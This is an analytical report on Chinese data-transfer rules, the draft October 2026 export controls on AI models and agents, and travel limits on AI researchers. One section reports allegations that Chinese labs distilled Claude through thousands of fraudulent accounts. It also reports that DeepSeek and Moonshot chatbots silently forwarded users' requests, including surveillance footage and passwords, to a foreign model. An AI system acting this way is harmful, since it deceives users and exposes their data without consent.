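Before sending a dataset to a partner in Singapore, Lin's employer must check whether it contains important data or personal information. The company then uses the CAC's provisions of 22 March 2024, which relaxed the earlier rules and took effect the same day, to determine which transfer route applies. The table follows Hao's (2024) translation, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. Companies count the people affected from 1 January of the current year.

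| What the company sends | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data | CAC security assessment |
| Personal information on at least 1 million people, or sensitive personal information on at least 10,000 | CAC security assessment |
| Personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | Neither an assessment, a contract nor certification |
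| Data from trade, academic cooperation, manufacturing or marketing that contain no personal information or important data | Neither an assessment, a contract nor certification |

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks, face a stricter rule and generally need an assessment to export any personal information. Some transfers are exempt whoever makes them, including those needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking.

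If the dataset needs a security assessment, the company first assesses whether the transfer is lawful and necessary and what risks it carries. It applies through the provincial cyberspace office, and the CAC then does its own assessment, as Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* describes. A favourable result lasts three years and can be extended. On the lighter route, the company signs a standard contract with the recipient that sets out the purpose, the scope and each side's responsibilities. It can instead obtain certification, and the measures implementing this option took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

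The company transfers the data only after that. It still has to inform the people whose information it sends, obtain their consent where the law requires it and assess the effect on their privacy. These duties apply even if the transfer is too small to require a security assessment, contract or certification.

Free-trade zones can loosen the rules further by publishing a "negative list". A company in the zone can export any data not on the list without using any of the three routes. Beijing's 2024 list covers five fields, including AI training data, according to *北京自贸区数据出境负面清单解读*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Rules for particular industries have also continued to change. DLA Piper (2026) reports new exemptions for carmakers. One covers personal data in security-flaw reports they have already sent to the industry ministry, provided the data are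 not classed as "important".

Since 2024, China has generally made it easier to send ordinary data abroad while keeping its controls on important data, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) interprets the CAC's recent guidance in the same way. Regulators do punish violations. Conventus Law reports that in January 2026 Shanghai's cyberspace office publicised two penalties for illegal transfers, one against a hotel management company that had sent users' data abroad.

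### Foreign users of Chinese databases

The transfer rules also affected people abroad who only wanted to consult Chinese databases. From 1 April 2023, CNKI, China's main database of academic literature, suspended foreign subscribers' access to its dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data, but not to its journal articles. It told them it was complying with the CAC's 2022 measures on security assessments. Wind, a Shanghai financial data company, reportedly cut some foreign clients off from company records at about the same time.

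The 2024 provisions weakened CNKI's legal reason for restricting foreign access, since they exempt data from academic cooperation that contain no personal information or important data. But they do not require database owners to restore access, and a cautious owner may still prefer to keep foreigners out. Closing such databases makes it harder for foreign analysts to follow Chinese research and trace who owns a company, but it does not protect a laboratory's internal files, which were never in them.

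### The grades applied to a laboratory's data

Web text is mostly ordinary data, but a large crawl of Chinese websites contains many people's names and details. Sending it abroad could require a security assessment because of the number of people alone. Text from foreign websites faces fewer restrictions. A company that brings personal information from abroad to China for processing may send it out again freely, as long as it adds no domestic personal information or important data. The company loses that exemption if its engineers mix the Chinese and foreign text into one training set.

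Licensed industrial data are the most likely to be important data. A grid operator or carmaker that supplies records for training may already be covered by its own regulator's catalogue, and the records keep their grade when a laboratory receives a copy. Evaluation results, which record how well a model performs on tests, normally contain no personal information and are probably ordinary data. A regulator might treat results as important if they show how a model could break into a particular Chinese power network, but the company would not need an assessment to export them until an authority had notified it or announced that such data were important.

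User conversations are the hardest data to grade because the laboratory does not choose what people type, and the same log can contain a recipe, a medical history and a company's source code. Most conversations are ordinary data with some personal information in them. A few may contain something that officials would consider important, and the laboratory may not know which ones until somebody reads them.

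### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

A CAC inquiry in September 2026 focused on user conversations. On 10 September the American company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accused seven Chinese laboratories of covertly using its Claude models for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi chatbot, of silently forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

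Some of these requests were sensitive. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese armed forces, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer working for a state-owned enterprise, exposed internal code and working passwords or keys from several Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. It also relayed a request from an employee of a Chinese technology company to analyse internal documents, so the specifications, organisation and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme reached an American company without any spying, according to Anthropic.

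On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the inquiry, citing people with knowledge of the matter. According to a post by one of the reporters, quoted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), the CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples Anthropic had given. Alibaba's campaign was much larger, at more than 151 million exchanges, but Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of forwarding its customers' requests. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's summary of the press report, *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to assess how serious the leak was. The officials feared that the companies had exposed military, police and business data to the United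 States and had broken China's data rules.

The most serious charge the CAC could bring would be exporting important data without an assessment. Beijing's list of important data for the car industry includes data from around military sites, which the Chengdu footage resembles, but that list does not govern chatbots, and Moonshot could answer that nobody had notified it that such material was important. The CAC could more easily show that the companies had sent personal information abroad without telling users or obtaining their consent. The companies could hardly claim that the transfer was necessary to carry out a contract, since the users had asked for an answer from a Chinese model. Anthropic counted requests, not people, so its figures do not show whether either company passed the threshold for an assessment. The ban on giving data to foreign courts and police would not apply, because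 Anthropic is a private company, although it states that it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

The inquiry was still open when Stan wrote on 22 September. The CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome appears to have been announced since. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI companies had begun their own audits, which may be an effect of the inquiry. The inquiry is separate from a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications, whose first results, in July, also involved DeepSeek, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026).

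The evidence about what the two companies forwarded comes from Anthropic, which competes with both and has an interest in stopping distillation. Still, the Chinese regulator took the accusation seriously enough to send officials to the companies' offices. Only two weeks earlier, after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, the foreign ministry had publicly told the United States to stop making false accusations.

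### Model weights and training methods

The Data Security Law does not mention model weights. On a literal reading of Article 3, they are data because they are an electronic record, so a laboratory must protect them as it protects its other files. The 2024 provisions do not require a company to apply for an assessment of weights as important data before sending them abroad, unless an authority has notified the company or publicly announced that such weights are important data.

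If a model has memorised its users' phone numbers and can reproduce them, its weights contain personal information in some sense, and an open-weight release publishes those weights worldwide. But the transfer rules depend on how many people's information leaves China, and that number is hard to determine for a set of weights. Song (2026), of the People's Public Security University of China, argues in *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径* that the legal framework for cross-border flows of generative AI data is still incomplete.

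Officials could also treat weights mainly as technology. Article 25 of the law already provides for export controls on some categories of data, and MOFCOM's draft AI entries for the export catalogue refer to the same data grades.

The law protects training methods even less. A written recipe counts as data because it is a record, so the laboratory has to take reasonable precautions with it, and Article 32 forbids anyone to steal it. But the law grades data by harm to the country or to the people concerned, not by what a method is worth to a competitor. It does not cover tacit knowledge until somebody writes it down, so a researcher who explains over dinner why her team abandoned an approach is not transferring data as the law defines it.

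Her email to the co-author would probably need no CAC procedure either, because it came from academic cooperation and contained no personal information and, as far as anyone had told her, no important data. If she had attached 5,000 Chinese users' conversations about their illnesses, her employer would have needed a standard contract or certification and, normally, the users' consent. The method might still be far more useful to a foreign laboratory than the conversations.

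## Export controls on algorithms, models and agents

China also controls algorithms and trained models as technology through the export catalogue. The catalogue first mattered to the AI industry in August 2020, when US President Donald Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. Much of that business's value lay in the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. On 28 August, while American companies were still negotiating to buy the business, MOFCOM and the science ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue's restricted list, along with AI interfaces such as speech recognition.

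ByteDance said it would comply with the new export controls, which required it to get a Chinese licence before handing over TikTok's algorithm. This gave the Chinese government a say in a sale that the US government was trying to force. The licence requirement contributed to the sale falling through, as did American court rulings and a change of president. When the two governments agreed on the outline of another TikTok deal in September 2025, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China said the deal would include licensing the algorithm.

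### How the catalogue works

The ministries first issued the catalogue in 2001. Technologies on its prohibited list may not leave China, and those on its restricted list need a licence. Unlisted technologies may leave without one, but the exporter has to register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

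The State Council's regulation on technology trade requires two approvals for a restricted export. Suppose the laboratory that employs Lin Yue wants to sell a restricted speech system to a company in Singapore. It must first apply for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to review the technology. The laboratory may not begin substantive negotiations without the letter, so it has to tell the government about the deal before agreeing on a price. Once both sides have signed a contract, the laboratory applies for an export licence, and officials have 15 working days to decide. The contract takes effect only when they issue the licence.

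The ministries revised parts of the catalogue in 2008, 2020 and 2023. They published another revision on 15 July 2025, which took effect the same day, according to IP March's *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again* (2025). Companies cannot count on a transition period to finish deals already under way.

China has a separate licensing system for dual-use items, which are goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and a regulation on dual-use items, according to CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime*. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 企业出海（三）*, written for the law firm Han Kun, that the two systems run in parallel and overlap only in part. A company may therefore have to check both.

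The catalogue applies only when technology leaves China, whereas the Export Control Law also covers a Chinese citizen or company that provides a controlled item to a foreign person, even within China. If Lin explained a controlled dual-use technology to a visiting foreign engineer in Hangzhou, that could count as an export under the law. If the technology appeared only in the catalogue, there would probably be no export until the engineer took the information out of China.

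### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies to China's export controls. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), computing clusters and information processing. The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

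Two of the AI entries concern hacking. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to write malicious code and keep altering it, and would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find flaws in software. The ministry's spokesperson justified the ban on the grounds that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

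The draft is not yet in force, so the 23 AI technologies need no new licence and the new prohibitions do not apply. Older entries, including the one on recommendation algorithms, remain in force. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have come out by early December 2026.

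The interim registration duty already applies and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers foreign takeovers, any transfer of ownership of listed technology to somebody abroad, and any licence to use it there. The Ministry of Commerce can add further cases by notice. Exporters register online, giving their own and the recipient's details, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The ministry's spokesperson said exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology falls under the draft entries.

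The announcement does not mention approval, so a company seems free to go ahead once it has registered. But officials know about the transfer in advance and can still contact the company. The registration requirement also affects people who would not think of themselves as exporters. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) cites Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who expects the requirement to affect cross-border investments and company deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

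### The tests for models

The annex to the announcement contains the technical tests, which Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out for the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*. The first question is what data the model learned from. The draft would prohibit the export of a model that provides services after training on China's core data, and restrict one trained on important data. A model trained on neither is still restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

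- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights);
- its abilities place it among the top ten models in the world.

A company can estimate the first figure with a standard rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small share of the parameters is active for any one token.

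Suppose Lin's laboratory trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations, about an eighth of the limit. To reach the limit with the same number of tokens, the model would need about 417 billion active parameters. This estimate leaves out later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If the ministry counts those too, the total could be much higher.

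If the same model had 2.5 trillion parameters in total and used 50 billion of them at a time, it would be well over the size limit but far below the computation limit. The size test therefore covers very large models that need relatively little computation to train. Outsiders can also apply it more easily, since companies that publish a model's size do not always reveal how much text they trained it on.

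The ranking test is the least certain of the three. Rong does not name a league table, and different tables rank models differently. A model can also drop out of the top ten within weeks if competitors release better ones. A company that applies for a licence in March may need to know whether officials will use the ranking from March or from the day they decide.

The data tests apply to models of any size. If Lin's laboratory adapts a small model using a grid operator's records that the operator's regulator has classed as important data, the model becomes restricted. A laboratory that is unsure how officials would grade its training data will also be unsure whether it needs a licence for the model.

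### Four Chinese models

The draft names no models, but journalists have identified several with more than 2 trillion parameters. Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Rong lists both and adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. Neither Chan nor Rong gives exact sizes for the other two models.

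| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Openness | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Open | Published version outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Open version, according to Rong | Published version outside the controls |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Global top ten, according to Rong | Full weights published under a permissive licence | Published version outside the controls |
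| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed | Restricted |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only one of the four below the size limit, and its ranking would make it restricted if DeepSeek had not already published it. The exception covers only what a company has published, so DeepSeek's unpublished training code and its next model could still need a licence, as could an improved version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot did not publish.

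ERNIE 5.0 is the clearest case for control, because Baidu has not released its weights. Foreigners could still use it through an app, but Baidu would have to apply for a licence to supply a copy for a foreign company's own servers.

### Agents, chips and computing clusters

The draft has two sets of tests for agents. Rong reports that under the first set, an agent technology is restricted if it meets all the conditions in any one row of this table.

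| Ability | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Working together | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing between them and 90% success when combining three or more kinds |

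Suppose Lin's colleagues build a programming agent that divides a job into 25 steps with 85% accuracy and completes 92% of the steps. It would meet the planning test. If it completed only 85% of them, it would not meet the test, but it could still be restricted for its use of tools. These percentages depend heavily on the tasks. An agent that succeeds on 92% of simple website repairs may manage half as many in a large banking system, so a company that wanted to avoid a licence would have a reason to test its agent on harder tasks. Rong thinks the controls could cover the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if their developers transferred them abroad or installed them there.

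The second set of tests is for agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. To fall under the controls, an agent must meet every condition: it must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents at once, control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of people on standard game tests. Rong connects these conditions with military uses but notes that systems built for video games could also qualify. Tencent and NetEase have game-playing AI that beats almost all human professionals. They could still sell the games abroad, but might need a licence to transfer the decision-making software.

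An agent's purpose can also move it from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The draft would ban the export of high-performance agents designed specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work. An agent that schedules deliveries might therefore qualify for a licence, while a version built to run the national power grid could not be exported.

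The chip entries cover design technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions designs for AI chips that pack or stack several components closely together. Rong considers the thresholds fairly low because they cover chips made with 14-nanometre technology, several generations behind the most advanced. Huawei could still sell finished chips abroad but would need a licence to sell the designs.

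The cluster entries apply to clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator cards, the processors that do most of the computation in training. They cover the high-speed links between processors and the software that keeps a training run going when some processors fail. According to Rong, a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete computing centre of that size to the Middle East or South-East Asia. Some of the skill in training a frontier model lies in running clusters like this, so these entries protect know-how that publishing the finished model would not reveal.

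### Ways of sending a model abroad

The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches people in other countries. The table lists the cases that the ministry's spokesperson distinguished.

| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The technology is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper | Outside the controls |
| The company makes a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
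| People abroad use the model through a programming interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The company installs unreleased restricted weights on servers abroad | Ordinary licence, or an automatic one in cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |

An automatic licence lets a company export almost as soon as it declares the export. It would also be available to companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards. Apps and small versions of a model that run on a user's own device are outside the controls.

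The spokesperson's answer about interfaces and apps covered only restricted models. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on core data, so a company with such a model could not safely assume from that answer that foreigners may use it through an app.

The rule is stricter about giving a restricted model's weights to one customer than about publishing them. Suppose Lin's laboratory has finished such a model and a bank in Dubai wants to run it on its own servers. The laboratory would need an ordinary licence, because the bank would hold the weights. If the laboratory published the weights instead, it would qualify for an automatic licence, and the bank could download them the next day.

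This makes sense if the ministry cares more about keeping Chinese open models popular than about keeping every strong model at home, and the spokesperson said the government wants to support open-source innovation. It also gives laboratories a reason to publish if they expect trouble getting a licence. But officials would still learn of a planned release from the declaration. If they objected to a model, they could press the company to hold it back without changing the published rule.

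DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their open releases and overseas licensing after registering, according to an article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reposted in 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. They did so within six days of the announcement, so registration does not seem to have delayed them much. However, Yuyuan Tantian does not name the models, and it was arguing that the rules would do little harm. Two early successes by leading companies are also little evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them.

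### Routine revision or change of course

The ministry presents the draft as routine. Its spokesperson said that the ministry has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, that most of the new entries have specific technical limits and that nearly all AI technology will remain free to export. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Leonhard Xu, of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics, partly agrees. He told reporters that an export control is usually not a ban, according to China Money Network.

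Others consider the change more important. Rong says it begins a stage in which China puts "technology sovereignty" first, and links it to the government's order to undo the sale of Manus. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that it could be a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the trade truce between China and the United States is fragile, and warned that Washington might soon retaliate.

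The draft is hard to accept as "routine" because the reported talks behind it went beyond what ministries usually need for a technical update. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models behind closed doors since June. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) about restricting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones.

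Yuyuan Tantian defends the draft and expects the system to help officials identify and cut off transfers that could endanger national security, and to give China more influence over international rules. It contrasts China's technical limits with American controls that treat countries differently. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the ministry has promised extra help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body that China proposed.

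The claim that the draft is narrow has better support. The ministries could have restricted foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and interfaces, but they did not. The US government went further for a time in June, when it asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models. Two lawyers who took part in the Chinese consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adjusted some of the AI entries over several months and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. They now want clearer instructions on how to apply the rules. Yuyuan Tantian is sympathetic to the government and chose which lawyers to quote, but the draft's many exemptions are consistent with their account.

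Much will depend on how officials use the ordinary licence. The draft would let them approve or refuse nearly every application, and they have no record yet of doing either for a large model.

### Export licences and theft

A licensing rule can still leave intruders fewer places to steal from. If officials refuse to let Lin's employer install an unreleased model at the bank in Dubai, nobody can copy it from the bank's servers or bribe the bank's engineers for it. The ministry seems to have reasoned similarly when it offered easier terms for a company's own cloud abroad, where the company controls the machines.

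Registration might also expose a foreign intelligence service posing as a customer, since the exporter has to name the recipient and the intended use. This works only if somebody checks these details. A well-prepared front company would have a plausible business and reason for wanting the model.

The rule is much less effective against human sources. Lin would not have to register her dinner in Singapore, even if she explained how to train a restricted model, because she would not be transferring ownership, granting a licence or changing who controls the technology. She would not have to register a job abroad either, if she took only what she remembered. An insider who sent the weights to a foreign government would probably break the export rules, but someone willing to risk a long sentence for espionage is unlikely to be deterred by the lack of an export licence.

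The exemption for interfaces also makes distillation possible. A foreign company can train its own model on a restricted Chinese model's answers without ever obtaining the weights, and the Chinese developer exports nothing under the ministry's definition. The developer can limit the number of questions or close suspicious accounts, but it has to do so itself.

Registration may itself create a new target for intelligence services. MOFCOM's online system will hold information about advanced technologies, their prices and the foreigners who want them. An intelligence service that broke into it would not obtain model weights, but it could learn which companies have technology worth stealing.

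The model tests also measure size, computing power and rank, and a model trained with a good method may fall below the limits on all three. Lin's team might first test a cheaper training method on a model with a few billion parameters, far below every limit. If its training data were ordinary, the small model could leave China without a licence. Anyone who obtained the method could use it on a much larger model.

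## Passports, travel approval and exit bans for AI staff

Data law and export licensing do little to control what Lin Yue knows. A travel limit might do more, because it could keep her from going to Singapore and explaining a training method there. Since March 2025, reporters have described several such limits on staff at private AI companies. Headlines tend to call them all bans or curbs, although some leave the researcher free to travel.

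### Advice, passports, approval and bans

| Limit | Who imposes it | Published legal ground | Effect on the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Officials | None needed | She may still go |
| Employer holding passports | The employer, perhaps on official instructions | None known for private companies | She cannot go until she gets the passport back |
| Travel approval | Government agencies | State Secrets Law for secret-related personnel; none known for other private staff | She may go if they agree |
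| Exit ban | A ministry, state security organ, court or immigration authority | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Counter-Espionage Law and the State Council's 2026 provisions, among others | Border officers stop her |

An official needs no legal power to advise Lin against visiting the United States, because she is legally free to ignore the advice. But she may not feel able to if her employer depends on the same officials for licences. The State Council's provisions on exit and entry, which took effect in September 2026, give one kind of travel advice a specific legal basis. Under them, immigration officers are to dissuade people, when necessary, from visiting countries at the highest level of risk. Those warnings concern dangers such as wars, crime, disasters and epidemics, not technology.

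Holding employees' passports has the weakest legal basis at private companies. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, and it allows courts, prosecutors, police and certain other state bodies to withhold one during a case. An employer could ask staff to hand in their passports voluntarily, but it is doubtful how freely an engineer could refuse.

A Chinese citizen with a valid passport can ordinarily leave the country unless the authorities stop her, but under travel approval she needs permission first. No published rule appears to impose this requirement on private AI staff who handle no state secrets. The agencies may be relying on their power to block departures. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, lets departments of the State Council stop a citizen from leaving if her departure might endanger national security or interests, and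 the Counter-Espionage Law contains a similar power. Neither law requires her to ask before each trip, but she has good reason to ask if officials can forbid the trip anyway.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the surrender of passports an exit ban in practice, applied informally and without court review. The effect is the same, because a researcher without a passport cannot fly abroad. But someone under a formal ban should normally receive a written decision with reasons and a way to challenge it, while an engineer whose company holds their passport may have no decision to challenge.

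### The press reports of 2025 and 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 March 2025 that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, the officials feared that travellers would leak sensitive information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that a foreign government would detain executives for diplomatic leverage. Such a detention has a precedent in Canada's arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the US government's request in December 2018. She could not go home for almost three years.

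Executives in AI and other strategic industries were advised to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary, but they were not banned from going. The Decoder's summary does not include the number of people warned, the number of sources the newspaper had, or any official reply.

Later in March, the technology news site The Information reported that staff at DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. The Decoder attributes this to insiders, again without giving a number, and says it is unclear whether the company or the authorities ordered it. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first reports that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, but a few lines later that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, took them from key research staff. If High-Flyer acted alone, this was a company security measure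 of doubtful legality. If officials told it to act, they were controlling private employees' travel more than a year before Bloomberg reported such controls at several firms.

At the time, DeepSeek employed about 130 people and High-Flyer about 200, so the passport rule cannot have affected many researchers. The Decoder also reports that officials in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, were screening potential investors before letting them meet the company's managers. That makes some government involvement in the passport rule more plausible but does not establish it. The Asia Business Daily reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris the month before, though he could have had many reasons for doing so.

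Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that government agencies had begun requiring individuals in advanced AI work to get approval before going abroad if the agencies considered them strategically important. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the sources asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive, and they did not specify how many people or which jobs the rule affected. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment before Information Age published its article.

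The Next Web's article on the Bloomberg report claims that top researchers at more firms were being asked to surrender their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg's sources had described approval for trips, not the surrender of passports. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek episode to 2026 instead of 2025, so its account is poor evidence that more employers are holding passports.

Bloomberg published a second report on 28 September 2026. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, several people familiar with the matter said that the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now also needed government approval to travel, even for a short trip. The people affected included founders of well-known start-ups. InternetUA reports that, according to two of the sources, agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for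 their families.

Bloomberg stressed that this was not a general ban on foreign travel, and that it was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff faced the same rule. The sources expected officials to add more names over time. Neither summary includes a reply from the government. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！* (2026) notes that requiring approval for relatives is not wholly new, because China's older limits on people in sensitive posts, such as nuclear scientists and heads of state-owned companies, have sometimes extended to their families.

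All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to three news organisations. The many other articles mostly repeat those four reports, so they should not count as confirmation. Still, the reports fit what is known of Chinese practice in the public sector, and the authorities reportedly stopped the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China in March 2026. Some people at Alibaba and DeepSeek probably do need approval to travel, but how many is much less certain. The Next Web writes that the controls might come to affect "several thousand researchers", but gives no basis for the figure.

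### The exit and entry provisions of September 2026

The State Council's provisions on exit and entry are public, unlike the rules that Bloomberg described. The government adopted them on 22 July (Mok 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*), published them on 31 July, and brought them into force on 15 September. Their 19 articles cover safety warnings for travellers, truthful applications, limits on exit and entry, and the agencies that arrange visas (孙 and 李 2026, *新华社权威快报丨《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行*). Most of this is not specific to AI.

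Article 4 contains three separate exit bans on Chinese citizens. The table follows the official text published by Xinhua.

| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Illegal or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the provincial government where the person lives in China once a diplomatic mission or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
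| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another responsible State Council department | No limit stated |

The ban for technology violations matters most to AI companies. It is the only one without a time limit, as Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper. It applies wherever the violation took place. Suppose the founder of Lin's laboratory installs a restricted recommendation system on a customer's servers in Dubai without a licence. MOFCOM could bar him from leaving China if it thought the transfer might endanger the country's technological security, and the provisions would not require it to say for how long.

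Lin could not be barred on this ground just for helping to build the system. The text requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger, and it does not count an engineer's knowledge as a breach. Newtalk's article of 1 October omits the requirement for a breach and treats the provisions as a legal basis for the tighter controls that followed. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, also treats them as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds, even where nobody has broken a particular law such as an export control.

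The wording of Article 4 is narrower than that reading. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation, also ties the ban to violations of export control, technology trade "or other regulations". The last phrase gives officials some room, but they still need a violation. They would have to use the older exit law or the Counter-Espionage Law to stop a researcher simply because of what she knew. The provisions neither require anyone to seek permission before a trip nor mention the families of technical staff, so they can hardly be the legal basis for the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported.

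They gain force whenever MOFCOM adds to its technology rules. The AI entries in the export catalogue are still in draft, so exporting a technology listed only there is not in itself a breach. However, a separate duty to register such exports has applied since 16 October, and ignoring it might be a breach. MOFCOM would still have to argue that the breach might endanger industrial or technological security, which would be hard if a company had merely filed late but easier if it had secretly sold an unreleased model.

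The second ban in the table covers conduct outside China. If Lin sold her employer's plans to a foreign intelligence service while in Singapore, officials could keep her from leaving again for up to three years after her return, probably in addition to prosecuting her. The text does not require a conviction. The period starts when the person returns, so the ban does not apply to anyone who stays abroad, and it gives a researcher who fears an accusation another reason not to return.

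Under Article 6, the authority that decides on a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The authority may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Border officers pass on only what the authority has told them to. A researcher may therefore first learn of a ban from an airport officer who cannot explain it.

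Article 3 could affect more people than exit bans do. Immigration officers checking a traveller's identity or reasons for travel may ask questions and demand documents and electronic data, and the traveller must cooperate. Officers can refuse to let a traveller leave if she lies, for example by describing a job interview in California as a holiday. Her employer is also responsible for any letter it writes in support of her application.

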